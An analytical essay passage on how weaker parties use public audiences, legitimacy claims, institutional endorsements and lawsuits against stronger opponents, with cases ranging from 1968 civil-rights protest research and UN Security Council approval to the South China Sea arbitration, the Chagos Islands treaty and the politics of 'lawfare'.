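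Newspapers of the time support the idea that the protests affected votes by reaching a wider audience. In a collection of 274,950 front-page headlines, nonviolent protest predicted more headlines about civil rights the next day, and violent protest predicted more about riots. Police violence against peaceful protesters brought more coverage, but the articles were still mostly about rights. Wasow had no county-level records of the news, so he could not test directly whether the coverage changed votes.

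The rainfall method has since come under heavy criticism. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Rain could affect the outcome through any of these rather than through the supposed cause, and many of these effects are large enough to overturn published results. Wasow's checks make it less likely that wet and dry counties would have voted differently anyway. But rain that week may also have kept people away from peaceful vigils for King, which could have influenced the vote. The rainfall estimates are also at least three times as large as those from the plain comparison for the same month. It seems safer to rely on the smaller figures, which do not depend on the weather.

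Robinson (2020), in *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research*, accepts Wasow's numbers but disputes what they measure. Many rioters did not want to elect Humphrey, then vice-president and a defender of the Vietnam War. Robinson adds that a riot after a murder is an outburst of anger, and that analysing it as a choice of tactics is misleading. If so, a weaker party may have little control over the event outsiders judge it by.

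Robinson also points to a result beyond votes, the Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed a week after King's death. Wasow's account is less encouraging, because the same legislation included an anti-riot measure that conservatives had backed. But Wasow also cites studies in which unrest led to higher welfare spending, and suggests that violence may both win concessions and increase support for repression. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, advises caution about applying any of this to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

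### Audiences that do not help

Many disputes never get an audience. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to a developing conflict was a bigger, unrelated one that took the public's attention away. Attention can also disappear quickly. According to the polls in Wasow's study, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem in December 1962. By the middle of 1963 the figure was 48%, and it then fell almost as fast as it had risen. A reporter in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, found even an unprecedented picket line dull because nobody had been hurt. A patient opponent can exploit this by leaving peaceful protesters alone.

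Other audiences care about a dispute but have no leverage over the parties. In November 1956 the UN General Assembly called on Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, and on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary. Britain and France, which needed American money and oil, withdrew their troops by Christmas. The Soviet Union, which did not depend on the countries that condemned it, kept its troops in Hungary.

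An audience with plenty of leverage may also take the stronger side. The riots of 1968 drew national attention, and Wasow estimates that they moved white voters towards Nixon. The villagers run the same risk if they take the quarry dispute to a county where many people are out of work. If 10,000 more people vote and only 45% of them oppose the quarry, the villagers lose by 1,200 votes instead of 200.

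## How legitimacy constrains a stronger opponent

Even a very strong party needs other people's cooperation. A government that goes to war relies on soldiers, taxpayers, a legislature and usually a few foreign bases, and a quarry company relies on its bank and the county. If enough of these people come to think the plan is wrong, the plan gets slower and more expensive, even though the government or company has the same resources as before. Legitimacy can therefore constrain a party that doesn't believe in it, because the people that party relies on may.

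All three of Hurd's reasons for obeying a rule may apply to a quarry company under a court order: bailiffs could shut the site, the bank won't lend to a firm in contempt of court, and the directors may think people ought to obey judges. A powerful state has no bailiffs to fear, so any restraint must come mostly from self-interest and legitimacy. Hurd argues that legitimacy also changes what an actor thinks its interests are. Most states take for granted that they should respect one another's sovereignty, which he finds hard to explain by fear or calculation alone. But people who think a law is illegitimate may break it on principle.

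*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides organisational legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive. Shopkeepers who accept the quarry because its workers buy lunch from them give it pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on self-interest. A neighbour who accepts it because the company carried out every study the county required gives it moral legitimacy. Things people take for granted, such as the county's right to issue permits, have cognitive legitimacy. The villagers' arguments can probably do most damage to the company's moral legitimacy, because the company can buy back the shopkeepers' goodwill and it is hard to start an argument about something nobody has thought to question.

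Legitimacy differs from legality, although a court ruling can be a source of legitimacy. Thomas (2013) distinguishes legal legitimacy from moral and social legitimacy, and NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo illustrates the difference. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and an independent international commission later called it illegal but legitimate.

### Why an endorsement raises support for war

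The United Nations Security Council can authorise force only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France vetoes it. It has no army to stop a great power that acts without its approval, but that approval does seem to affect public opinion. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* covers every militarised dispute between states from 1945 to 2001 and finds that Council support added up to 9 points to an American president's approval rating. Several researchers, including Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, have found that Americans support military action more when the Council has endorsed it.

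There are at least three possible reasons why an endorsement from the UN Security Council matters. First, it may be a signal about the war itself. *Coercion Through IOs* argues that the Council's members have such different interests that foreign leaders and publics can learn something from their agreement about the intervening state's intentions and the likely consequences. If even Russia and China accept a war, its aims are probably limited. Second, an endorsement may suggest that other countries will share the burden. After the Council authorised the Gulf War of 1991, allies covered about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost to the United States. Third, people may think it wrong to start a war without other countries' agreement.

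Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, tried to separate these explanations. In the first of several American surveys, 1,000 people read an invented news story about armed groups killing thousands of civilians. The US government wanted to intervene in every version, but Chu randomly varied whether NATO and the Security Council approved. Support for intervention was 26.4 percentage points higher when NATO approved and the Council opposed than when both opposed. Adding the Council's approval raised support by only another 4.3 points, which could have been chance. In a smaller survey that also included a version where only the Council approved, NATO's endorsement raised support by 15.7 points on average and the Council's by 6.

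The signalling explanation does not easily account for these results, because it implies that an endorsement from a group of American allies should be less informative than one from a body that includes Russia and China. Chu checked whether people misunderstood the two organisations. In a Japanese survey, 55% of respondents gave answers implying that the Council's approval for a war is very hard to get, compared with 5% for NATO's. But respondents who thought an organisation's approval was harder to get were not significantly more swayed by it.

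Chu also estimated how much of the 26.4 points came from changes in particular beliefs.

| Belief about the intervention | Share of NATO's effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It would improve America's reputation | 6.7 |
| Other countries would join in | 3.9 |
| It would stop the crisis spreading | 3.2 |
| It fitted humanitarian norms | 1.5 |
| American casualties were unlikely | 1.3 |
| Retaliation was unlikely | 0.6 |
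| Unexplained | 9.2 |

Chu reads the first two rows as evidence of social motives: people want their country to look good to its friends and to act together with them. The second row could equally mean that people want to share the cost. To test that, Chu told some people in a later survey how many lives the operation would save and how much it would cost, and promised that no ground troops would go. NATO's approval was worth 26.9 points among people given this information and 25.7 among the rest, so money and casualties probably don't explain much of the effect.

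The estimates in the table are less reliable than the overall effect, because Chu randomly assigned the endorsements but not the beliefs. Since NATO either supported or opposed the war, part of the 26.4 points may be a penalty for ignoring an objection. The rally study also found no significant effect for regional security organisations, which is hard to reconcile with Chu's results. This may be because NATO rarely took a position on such wars before the 1990s.

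Evidence on a different kind of approval, the consent of the people being rescued, supports the norm explanation. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) asked 3,360 Americans to judge ten versions of a mission to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing in an invented country. The versions varied at random in the chance of success, the expected civilian deaths and whether the minority wanted to be rescued. Consent raised support about as much as a better chance of success did. It mattered even when the mission was expected to cost nothing, and it didn't matter more when the mission was riskier. If people had treated consent only as a clue to how the mission would go, it should have mattered most when the outcome was in doubt.

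### Approval as a way to coordinate

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, thinks governments and citizens go to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of using force, rather than for a moral or legal judgement. States that want to limit American power without losing the benefits of cooperation have to agree on when the United States has gone too far, and a Council decision gives them a shared answer.

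Suppose a great power can launch an invasion from either of two small countries, so it has to give up only if both refuse. Refusing costs a country $1 billion in lost aid, and stopping the war is worth $3 billion to each. If both refuse, each gains $2 billion. If only one does, it loses $1 billion and the war goes ahead from next door. When a country thinks its neighbour will refuse with probability *p*, its expected gain from refusing is

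3*p* − 1 (in billions of dollars),

so it should refuse only if *p* is above one third. Both refusing and both agreeing are stable outcomes. A public vote in the Council can move the two countries from one to the other by changing what each expects of its neighbour, even if neither government cares about international law.

This explanation differs from the others because the Council's decision doesn't have to contain new information about the war. It also gives the weaker side a goal, since a small state that can't win the argument in Washington may still be able to deny the United States a favourable vote that hesitant allies are waiting for.

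The details of the vote may matter less than this suggests, at least to the public. Atsushi Tago's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (LSE, 2015) describes experiments in which Tago and Maki Ikeda asked people in Japan about hypothetical American operations in the Middle East. Support was about the same whether the Council approved unanimously, approved with some members against, or was blocked by Russian and Chinese vetoes. Support was lower only when the United States never asked the Council. Tago and Ikeda concluded that the public gives credit for trying. Chu thinks the Japanese respondents cared about democratic allies such as Britain and France, and discounted the vetoes because they came from Russia and China.

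Opposition among allies can make it harder for a stronger state to use force, as the United States found in Syria in 2013. Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and the Syrian government then killed over 1,000 civilians with them. Russia would have vetoed any UN resolution authorizing a strike, so Obama turned to Britain and France for support. In August, the British Parliament voted against taking part, and French opinion then hardened against a strike. Only about a third of Americans supported one. Obama asked Congress for approval, didn't get it, and accepted a deal with Russia to remove the weapons. Americans had been fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan for a decade, so they might have opposed another war whatever the allies did.

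### Trapped by earlier promises

An endorsement depends on what others will approve now, but a weaker party can also use what the stronger side has approved in the past. *The Community Trap* (2001), by the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, explains the European Union's eastward enlargement this way.

After the communist governments fell in 1989, countries such as Poland and Hungary wanted to join what was then the European Community. They had very little to bargain with, because they needed its market far more than it needed theirs. Germany, Britain and Denmark favoured enlargement, but Spain, Portugal and Greece would have to share their regional aid with the new members, and French farmers feared cheap competition. The Community at first offered the applicants trade agreements without a promise of membership. Schimmelfennig argues that it would have offered no more than this if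 its members had bargained only over their interests.

But for decades the members had described their project as a community of all Europe's liberal democracies. The preamble to the 1957 Treaty of Rome invited other European peoples who shared its ideal to join. The applicants and their supporters often quoted these commitments, and could add that Greece, Spain and Portugal had joined as young democracies. A government that disliked enlargement couldn't say so openly without appearing to disown what it had said about Europe, so it argued about timing and conditions. In 1993 the members accepted the principle of eastern membership, and in 2004 eight formerly communist countries joined. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, meaning that the opponents had to act consistently with principles they had publicly endorsed.

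Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Anna Vachudova argue, less flatteringly, that the existing members had good reasons to agree to enlargement anyway, because it was fairly cheap and gave them stability and larger markets. The terms of entry fit this view. Farmers in the new countries started on 25% of the direct payments that western farmers received, and existing members could keep out eastern workers for up to seven years.

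Accession required unanimity, and entrapment explains better than this account does why no reluctant government used its veto. Perhaps the applicants' arguments won them admission, while the members' bargaining power decided the terms. Germany also supported the applicants, and it's not clear that quoting a preamble would have been enough if such a powerful member hadn't quoted it too.

### When the opponent has no acceptable reply

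Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson set out the conditions for this kind of victory in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public. The claimant proposes a way of seeing the issue and says what follows from it. The opponent can accept both parts, reject both, or accept one and dispute the other. Rhetorical coercion occurs when the public accepts the claim and the opponent has no reply that the public would also accept. The opponent gives way without being persuaded, so there is no need to know what it really believes.

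In the quarry dispute, the villagers say the company promised never to endanger a water supply, so it must not dig below the water table. The company can accept the promise and produce a hydrologist who says the wells are safe, or it can insist that the real issue is jobs. The promise does little to constrain the company unless the public cares more about the water than about jobs and the hydrologist isn't credible.

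Krebs and Jackson apply the model to the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men the army has conscripted since 1956. Druze leaders argued that the Druze deserved equal treatment because they shared the duty of military service. Jewish politicians had long linked service to full citizenship, so they found the claim hard to reject, and the Druze won some concessions. Most Muslim and Christian Arabs did not serve, so they couldn't make the same argument.

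The argument did not always work in later disputes. In 2018 Israel passed a law that defined the country as the nation-state of the Jewish people. Druze officers and tens of thousands of supporters protested, pointing to Druze military service. The government replied that the law left individual rights untouched, and enough of its voters accepted this for the law to stay.

Opponents of Turkey's application to the European Union also found an acceptable reason to resist it. The member states opened negotiations in 2005, when refusing would have looked like breaking their promises. As Turkey's government became more authoritarian, member states that had never wanted Turkey to join could object on democratic grounds, and the talks stalled.

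### Expansion in acceptable language

Stronger and rising states can use legitimacy too. In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), Stacie Goddard argues that great powers decide whether to resist a rising state partly based on the reasons it gives for expanding. Her cases include Prussia, which in 1864 was weaker than the other great powers combined.

In late 1863 Denmark adopted a constitution that tied the duchy of Schleswig more closely to the kingdom, breaking promises it had made around the time of the London treaty of 1852. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, presented the invasion that followed as a defence of the treaty settlement, which appealed to conservative governments. He could also appeal to German nationalists, who wanted to end Danish rule in the duchy. Britain had hinted that it would help Denmark, but stayed out. Within seven years Prussia had beaten Austria and France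 and united Germany under its king.

Goddard thinks such language works best when different audiences can each find their own principles in it, and when the other powers already worry that the existing order is weak. It can also stop working. In 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the German-speaking Sudetenland in the name of self-determination, a principle Britain had helped write into the peace of 1919. He could not use that principle to justify occupying Prague in March 1939, and by the end of that month Britain had promised to defend Poland.

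Both cases have more ordinary explanations. In 1864 Britain had a small army and no ally willing to fight beside it, and in 1938 it was still rearming. Language may have mattered mostly because it gave ministers who already wanted to avoid war a respectable reason to do so.

### Is it only cheap talk?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and interest, would extend that doubt to every case here. Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) argues that rulers profess norms and break them when it suits them. If states appeal to principle only when they give up little by doing so, then cases in which they kept their word don't show that principle constrained them. The obvious example is Iraq in 2003, when the United States failed to get a resolution authorising the invasion and invaded anyway.

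The historian Quentin Skinner pointed out that even an insincere speaker has to behave roughly as a sincere one would or lose the benefit of the claim. Bismarck, for example, had to bring Austria along and keep talking about the treaty. Powerful states also spend resources on legitimacy. They make concessions and side payments to get a unanimous Security Council vote, although nine votes are enough. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) notes that governments constrained by public opinion may change their policies to win outside approval.

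A state that goes to war without UN approval can also lose help from its allies. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament fell three votes short of letting American troops invade Iraq from the north. Opponents had cited the lack of a UN resolution authorizing the war, though most Turks disliked the war anyway.

The disagreement is easier to assess as a matter of price. Let *V* be what an action is worth to a powerful state, *C* its material cost, and *L* the extra cost of acting without legitimacy. Legitimacy changes the decision only if

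*C* < *V* < *C* + *L*.

Realists claim that *L* is usually close to zero. The experiments and the Turkish vote suggest that it is larger, at least for democracies, but no one has shown that it is large enough to stop a government that badly wants to act. The Bush administration thought a great deal was at stake in Iraq, whereas Obama was never keen on bombing Syria. An appeal to legitimacy should therefore help a weaker party most when its opponent is already undecided.

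### Who makes the claim

In another of Chu's surveys, of 598 Americans, some people read that the United States, Canada and several European countries supported or opposed an intervention. Others read that NATO, whose members include those countries, supported or opposed it. The case for war and the countries behind it were the same in both versions. The difference between support and opposition was 15.5 points when the survey named only the countries and 32.8 points when it named NATO. Chu compares this to a pastor whose political opinion carries more weight with the congregation from the pulpit than at a town meeting.

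The audience also has to recognise the institution as its own. Chu tested endorsements from NATO, the Security Council and the Arab League on 1,839 people in Egypt, and only the Arab League's endorsement had a significant effect.

This gives states a reason to collect endorsements in a particular order. SMU's *How Military Interveners Overcome Opposition at the United Nations* (2020) describes research finding that states do better at the Security Council if they first win over a regional body, such as the African Union, and then use its backing to press the members holding out. France has been especially successful at this. The regional body is often easier to persuade, and its approval carries more weight at the Council than France's own arguments would.

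Skill with words helps at each step, but it can't replace recognition from the audience. An outsider with a better argument, whether a student, a small state or an AI model, usually has to find someone the audience already accepts to make it. Even if the villagers wrote an excellent report on the aquifer, the county board would pay more attention to a short letter from the state geologist.

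## Lawfare, or moving the dispute into law

People who would never take the weaker party's word may still accept a court's judgement, and in many disputes they also have to obey it. A lawsuit changes who decides the dispute and under which rules, and it often has to change the question too, because judges answer only legal questions.

Moving a dispute into law during a war is called "lawfare", but the word is older than its military meaning. Lobo (2021), in *From 'Lawfare' to 'Lawcraft'*, traces it to a 1975 book chapter by two Australians, John Carlson and Neville Yeomans, who complained that Western courtrooms had replaced the search for truth with combat. In a 2001 essay, Dunlap defined lawfare as the use of law as a weapon of war. The essay was partly a warning that fighters were hijacking the rule of law, to the detriment of humanitarian values. By 2008 he had settled on defining it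 as the use of law as a substitute for traditional military means, and in *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?* (2010) he insisted that he had always meant the term to be neutral.

Several of Dunlap's examples are American. In 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to some commercial satellite pictures of Afghanistan, which kept them from the enemy without military action. Sanctions stopped Iraq from buying aircraft and spare parts, and no Iraqi planes took off to resist the 2003 invasion.

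China first complained about the rules of war and then started using them. Dunlap quotes a Chinese colonel who said in 1999 that the West had set those rules and that "if you use those rules, then weak countries have no chance". In 2003 China officially adopted "three warfares": psychological, media and legal. Finkelstein (2017), reviewing *Lawfare: Law as a Weapon of War* by the American law professor Orde Kittrie, notes that China has since produced handbooks on legal warfare for its operatives. Kittrie thinks China wages legal warfare much more systematically than the United States does.

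Kittrie counts an action as lawfare if it uses law to get an effect that someone might otherwise seek by force and is partly meant to weaken an adversary. He divides lawfare into two types. Instrumental lawfare uses a legal tool directly, such as a lawsuit, a sanction or a contract. Compliance-leverage disparity is the advantage one side gains when law constrains its opponent more than itself, as when fighters hide in a hospital because the other army won't shell it.

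Jill Goldenziel widened the definition of lawfare in *Law as a Battlefield* (2021). Her definition includes both using law to gain an objective against a particular adversary and using it to make one's own aims look more legitimate or the adversary's less so. The second part matters because many international rulings affect only legitimacy, at least at first.

### From a rule to a cost

To use the law against a stronger opponent, a party needs a rule that binds the opponent, a forum with jurisdiction, and standing to bring the claim. It then needs a ruling, or at least a case that stays open for a while. Finally, somebody has to turn the ruling or the case into consequences that matter to the opponent, and the effort can fail at any of these steps.

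A government can avoid a treaty's courts by not joining the treaty, but then it can't use them either. Dombrowski and Reich (2026) point out in *Lawfare Is Not Enough* that the United States has no lawfare options under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it never ratified the convention.

Jurisdiction is an even more common obstacle in disputes between states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only if both governments have consented, and governments attach conditions to their consent. Britain's consent excluded disputes with other Commonwealth members. In 2004 Mauritius considered leaving the Commonwealth to sue Britain over the Chagos Islands, and Britain promptly extended the exclusion to former members.

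Standing is usually easier to establish for people with a direct injury. The villagers in the quarry dispute probably have it if the digging threatens their own wells, but a water charity in the capital may not.

A case can be expensive for the defendant even if the plaintiff never wins it. Suppose a lawsuit delays the quarry by *m* months at a cost of *d* a month, the company has a probability *p* of losing a permit worth *V*, and its lawyers charge *c*. The case then costs the company, on average,

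*md* + *pV* + *c*.

A delay of 14 months at $100,000 a month, a 25% chance of losing a $4 million permit and $200,000 in fees bring the lawsuit's expected cost to the company to $2.6 million. If the company were certain to win, the case would still cost it $1.6 million, so it might well offer the villagers something to drop it. But this only works if the lawsuit stops the digging. Judges often require a plaintiff who wants work halted to promise to cover the other side's losses if the case fails, and four hundred villagers may not be able to do that. If the work goes on and the company is certain to win, the lawsuit costs it only the $200,000 in fees. Rich companies can also use the cost of a lawsuit against their critics, by suing them for defamation and waiting for their money to run out.

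The last step is often the hardest, especially against a state, because no bailiff can force a state to comply. In 1986 Nicaragua won an ICJ case against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

When no one can enforce a ruling, the weaker side needs others to put pressure on the stronger side. Insurers and banks are especially useful because they will withdraw if they see a legal risk larger than their profit on the business, even if they don't think the claim is just. Allies and voters are harder to persuade because they have to care about the ruling or the institution that issued it.

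The opponent's own lawyers can matter too. Before the invasion of Iraq, Michael Boyce, the head of Britain's armed forces, wanted a plain assurance that the war was lawful. The attorney general gave him one, and the troops went in. But a government that badly wants to act can generally find a lawyer to approve. Finkelstein's example is the Bush administration's secret memos justifying torture.

### A ship without insurance

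In June 2012 the cargo ship *Alaed* was carrying attack helicopters from Russia to Syria, where Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting an uprising. Britain wanted to stop the delivery but could not board the ship without risking a wider conflict. As Finkelstein recounts from Kittrie's book, Britain persuaded the insurer, the Standard Club, to cancel the ship's cover. The ship turned round and took the helicopters back to Russia.

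The European Union had an arms embargo on Syria, but a term in a private insurance contract stopped the ship, without any court ruling. The insurer told the owner that cover had ended automatically because of the nature of the voyage. Ports may turn away an uninsured ship, and an accident could ruin its owner. The British government therefore had to convince only the insurer, which had much more to lose from breaking sanctions than from losing a customer.

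The effect on the war was small. Russia said the helicopters already belonged to Syria and had only been sent for repair, and it planned to put the ship under the Russian flag and try again. Assad's air force kept bombing for years. A method like this also becomes less effective as the target finds substitutes. Since 2022, Russia has moved much of its oil in ageing tankers that don't use the big Western insurers, so pressure on insurers in London would not stop them.

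### The Philippines against China

In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. The Philippines could not retake the reef by force. In January 2013 it started an arbitration against China under the Law of the Sea Convention, which both countries had ratified.

The Philippines could not ask who owned the reefs, because the convention doesn't cover sovereignty over land. It couldn't ask for a sea boundary either, because China had used Article 298 of the convention to opt out of compulsory rulings on boundaries. Its lawyers instead asked whether China had any historic right to the resources inside its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the South China Sea, and whether the disputed features were full islands, rocks or reefs that disappear at high tide. A full island can give its owner an economic zone of 200 nautical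 miles. A rock gives only 12 nautical miles of territorial sea, and a reef that disappears at high tide normally gives nothing. If the Spratly archipelago had no full islands, much of China's claim near the Philippine coast would fail, whoever owned the reefs.

China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled for the Philippines on almost every point, including both of these. Williams and Livingston (2016), in another review of Kittrie's book, note that the award is binding but the tribunal has no way to enforce it. China rejected the award and kept the artificial islands it had built. Since then, its coast guard has often used water cannon on Philippine boats.

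Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines less than two weeks before the award, soon set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment. Within days of his visit to Beijing that October, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, which the award had not achieved. Chinese ships later drove the fishermen out again. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., has gone back to citing the award.

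Dombrowski and Reich are more positive about the effects elsewhere. They argue that most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations sided with the ruling, which was unusual for them, and that several then restated their own claims in terms of the convention. The United States and its allies could also cite the ruling when they challenged China's claims. But some of this evidence is ambiguous. Vietnam, one of their examples, has been building artificial islands, much as China did. They also cite Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner's view that international law can rarely make a state act against its vital interests. The ruling probably improved the Philippines' position with other governments, but it did not give the country control of any reef.

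### The Chagos Islands

Mauritius was less able to attract the world's attention than the Philippines, but its opponent, Britain, cared more about courts. In 1965, Britain separated the Chagos archipelago from Mauritius, which became independent three years later. According to the UK government (2025), Britain promised at the time to cede the islands to Mauritius once it no longer needed them for defence. Britain then removed between 1,500 and 2,000 islanders so that the United States could have a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island.

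Britain had blocked Mauritius from suing it at the ICJ, so Mauritius sought an advisory opinion through the UN General Assembly, which can request one without the consent of the states involved. The Assembly voted 94 to 15 to do so in 2017. Britain objected that the request was really about a dispute between two countries. In February 2019 the court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius unlawfully and should end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 116 votes to 6.

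UN Geneva (2024) reports that Britain at first dismissed the opinion as merely advisory. But other bodies began to act on it. In 2021 a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal treated Mauritius as the sovereign in a boundary case with the Maldives, and the Universal Postal Union stopped recognising the territory's British stamps. A Conservative government opened negotiations with Mauritius in November 2022. Labour finished them, and the two countries signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. That morning, two Chagossian women who opposed the deal got a High Court order to stop the signing, but another judge lifted it in time for the governments to sign that afternoon.

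Under the treaty, Mauritius gets sovereignty and Britain leases Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) puts the rent at no less than £120 million a year. Keir Starmer's government argued that it needed the deal to protect the base, because an international court might otherwise rule against Britain's claim. Critics thought the government was paying to give away territory because of a non-binding opinion. In both accounts, the opinion was a major reason for the deal.

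The deal then met opposition from the United States. Frost (2026), in *What Next for the Chagos Islands?*, explains that the new treaty can't take effect until Britain and America exchange formal letters amending their own 1966 agreement about the islands. The Trump administration had welcomed the treaty in 2025, but in January 2026, during a quarrel with Britain over Greenland, Donald Trump called it an act of "GREAT STUPIDITY". Britain's initial refusal to let American aircraft attack Iran from Diego Garcia made matters worse.

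The treaty's British opponents also turned to law. In the House of Lords, the Conservatives tabled an amendment asserting that ratification would breach the 1966 agreement. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that this misreads the agreement's purpose. The legal question hardly mattered by then, because Britain was unwilling to go ahead without American support. The bill to ratify the treaty ran out of time in May.

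In November Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement". He and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026) reports that Mauritius is considering legal action if that effort fails. As of early December 2026, Britain has not ratified the treaty and still governs the islands.

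Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, got Britain, a permanent member of the Security Council, to sign away the Chagos Islands. It did so mainly through law, together with votes in the General Assembly. But the legal pressure fell on Britain, and the United States, which had never been the defendant, could block the result. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers when it offered the long lease. That seems right, although Britain would hardly have signed anything that put the base at risk.

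### When law constrains one side more

A party can also gain from law without filing anything, if the law constrains its opponent more than it constrains the party itself. The air war in Afghanistan is a well-documented example of this "compliance-leverage disparity", though the two sides described it very differently.

The law of war forbids strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so some strikes that may kill civilians are lawful. NATO promised more restraint than the law required. In June 2007 a spokesman said its forces would not fire on positions if they knew civilians were nearby, and a year later another ruled out any strike likely to cause even one civilian casualty. American officers reported in 2008 that Taliban fighters were deliberately placing themselves among civilians. One American official said that fighters had held a wedding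 party hostage while shooting at US troops, to draw an airstrike onto the guests. In Dunlap's view, NATO's own promises had given the Taliban a legal sanctuary as good as any fortress with anti-aircraft guns.

The Taliban said that foreign aircraft were killing villagers and that NATO was trying to shift the blame. In 2009 their leadership issued a code of conduct that told fighters to avoid harming civilians. In August 2010 they rejected a UN report blaming insurgents for most civilian casualties. They proposed a joint commission with the UN, NATO and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference to investigate, but nothing came of the proposal.

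Neither account is fully accurate. The UN attributed about three quarters of civilian casualties in the first half of 2010 to insurgents, many of them from roadside bombs and suicide attacks, which does not fit the code of conduct. But complaints about airstrikes also had some basis in fact. After a strike on the village of Azizabad in August 2008, the US military at first acknowledged five to seven civilian deaths. The UN counted 90, and a later American inquiry accepted 33.

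Dunlap also argues that self-imposed limits backfired. General Stanley McChrystal tightened the rules for airstrikes in June 2009, and civilian deaths then rose to record levels. The UN figures for early 2010 make this argument less convincing. Civilian casualties were 31% higher than a year earlier, but those caused by NATO and Afghan government forces had fallen by 30%, while those caused by insurgents had risen by 53%. Fewer airstrikes may have left more insurgents alive to plant bombs, as Dunlap's argument implies, but many more foreign troops were also in the country and there was much more fighting, so it is hard to tell whether the tighter rules contributed. Dunlap doubts that civilian deaths necessarily create more enemies. However, Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that insurgent attacks in a district increased in the weeks after NATO forces killed civilians there, which would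 give NATO a military reason for restraint as well as a legal one.

Lobo asks how compliance-leverage disparity differs from ordinary war crimes. The act is often the same, since using civilians as a shield is a crime whatever the motive. Kittrie's term describes why the crime gives an advantage against a law-abiding army. As Finkelstein explains, an army's duties to civilians don't lapse when the other side breaks the rules. Such an army can therefore expect opponents to use civilian shields repeatedly.

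States have some defences against lawfare. In Gaza in 2008 and 2009, Israel attached camera teams to almost every army unit so that it could answer accusations quickly, though it still got very bad press in much of the world. NATO had more success after the Kosovo war, when a UN war crimes tribunal looked into its bombing. According to Williams and Livingston, NATO and the Clinton administration answered every question the prosecutor asked and gave detailed reasons for each choice of target. The prosecutor found no basis for an investigation. The most effective defence is probably to commit fewer crimes, since the most damaging accusations can be true. Dunlap considers the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib the worst setback the US military suffered between 2001 and 2009.

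### The quarrel over the word

Critics of the term "lawfare" think it makes a legitimate claim sound like an attack. The Pentagon's 2005 National Defense Strategy listed judicial processes alongside terrorism as part of a "strategy of the weak". Dombrowski and Reich describe the lawsuits over detention at Guantánamo Bay as a clear example of lawfare, yet the Supreme Court ruled for detainees in several of those cases. When a claim is good enough to win in the defendant's own highest court, calling it a weapon gives little reason to think it shouldn't have been brought.

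Finkelstein accepts the concept of lawfare but thinks Kittrie applies it too broadly. Kittrie counts the Palestinian Authority's campaign for recognition as a state as lawfare against Israel. Finkelstein replies that Palestinians believe they are entitled to a state, and that their campaign is not merely a substitute for military tactics. Lobo has a similar difficulty classifying human rights groups, which openly choose test cases for strategic reasons. It's not clear what separates them from people accused of lawfare, apart from whether the speaker likes their cause.

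Dunlap answers that law can benefit bad people without being bad itself, and that he wanted a catchy term to interest soldiers in law, not a theory for academics. In a later blog post, *Yes, there is consensus that 'lawfare' exists*, he disputes doubts raised by the founders of the website *Lawfare*. But he no longer controls how people use the word, and most now encounter it in domestic politics, where it is nearly always an accusation.

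In Brazil, both sides of politics have complained of lawfare. Lawyers for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the left-wing former president, said his prosecution for corruption was lawfare. He went to prison in 2018 and could not run in that year's election, which Jair Bolsonaro won. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled the convictions and found that the trial judge, who had since served as Bolsonaro's justice minister, had been biased. Lula beat Bolsonaro in 2022. Prosecutors then charged Bolsonaro with plotting a coup, which his supporters also called lawfare. The Supreme Court convicted him in 2025.

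In the United States, Trump and his allies called the four criminal cases against him lawfare. After he returned to office, his opponents used the word for the 2025 indictments of James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud.

A defendant who makes this accusation shifts the dispute from whether they broke the law, which a court decides on evidence, to why the prosecutor chose them, which voters can decide without reading any of the evidence. A politician who expects to lose in court has good reason to prefer the second question, because winning an election can end a prosecution. A New York jury convicted Trump in May 2024, voters elected him in November, and the Justice Department then dropped its two federal cases against him because it does not prosecute a sitting president. It is unclear how much the accusation helped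 him win, since many people voted for him because of prices or immigration.

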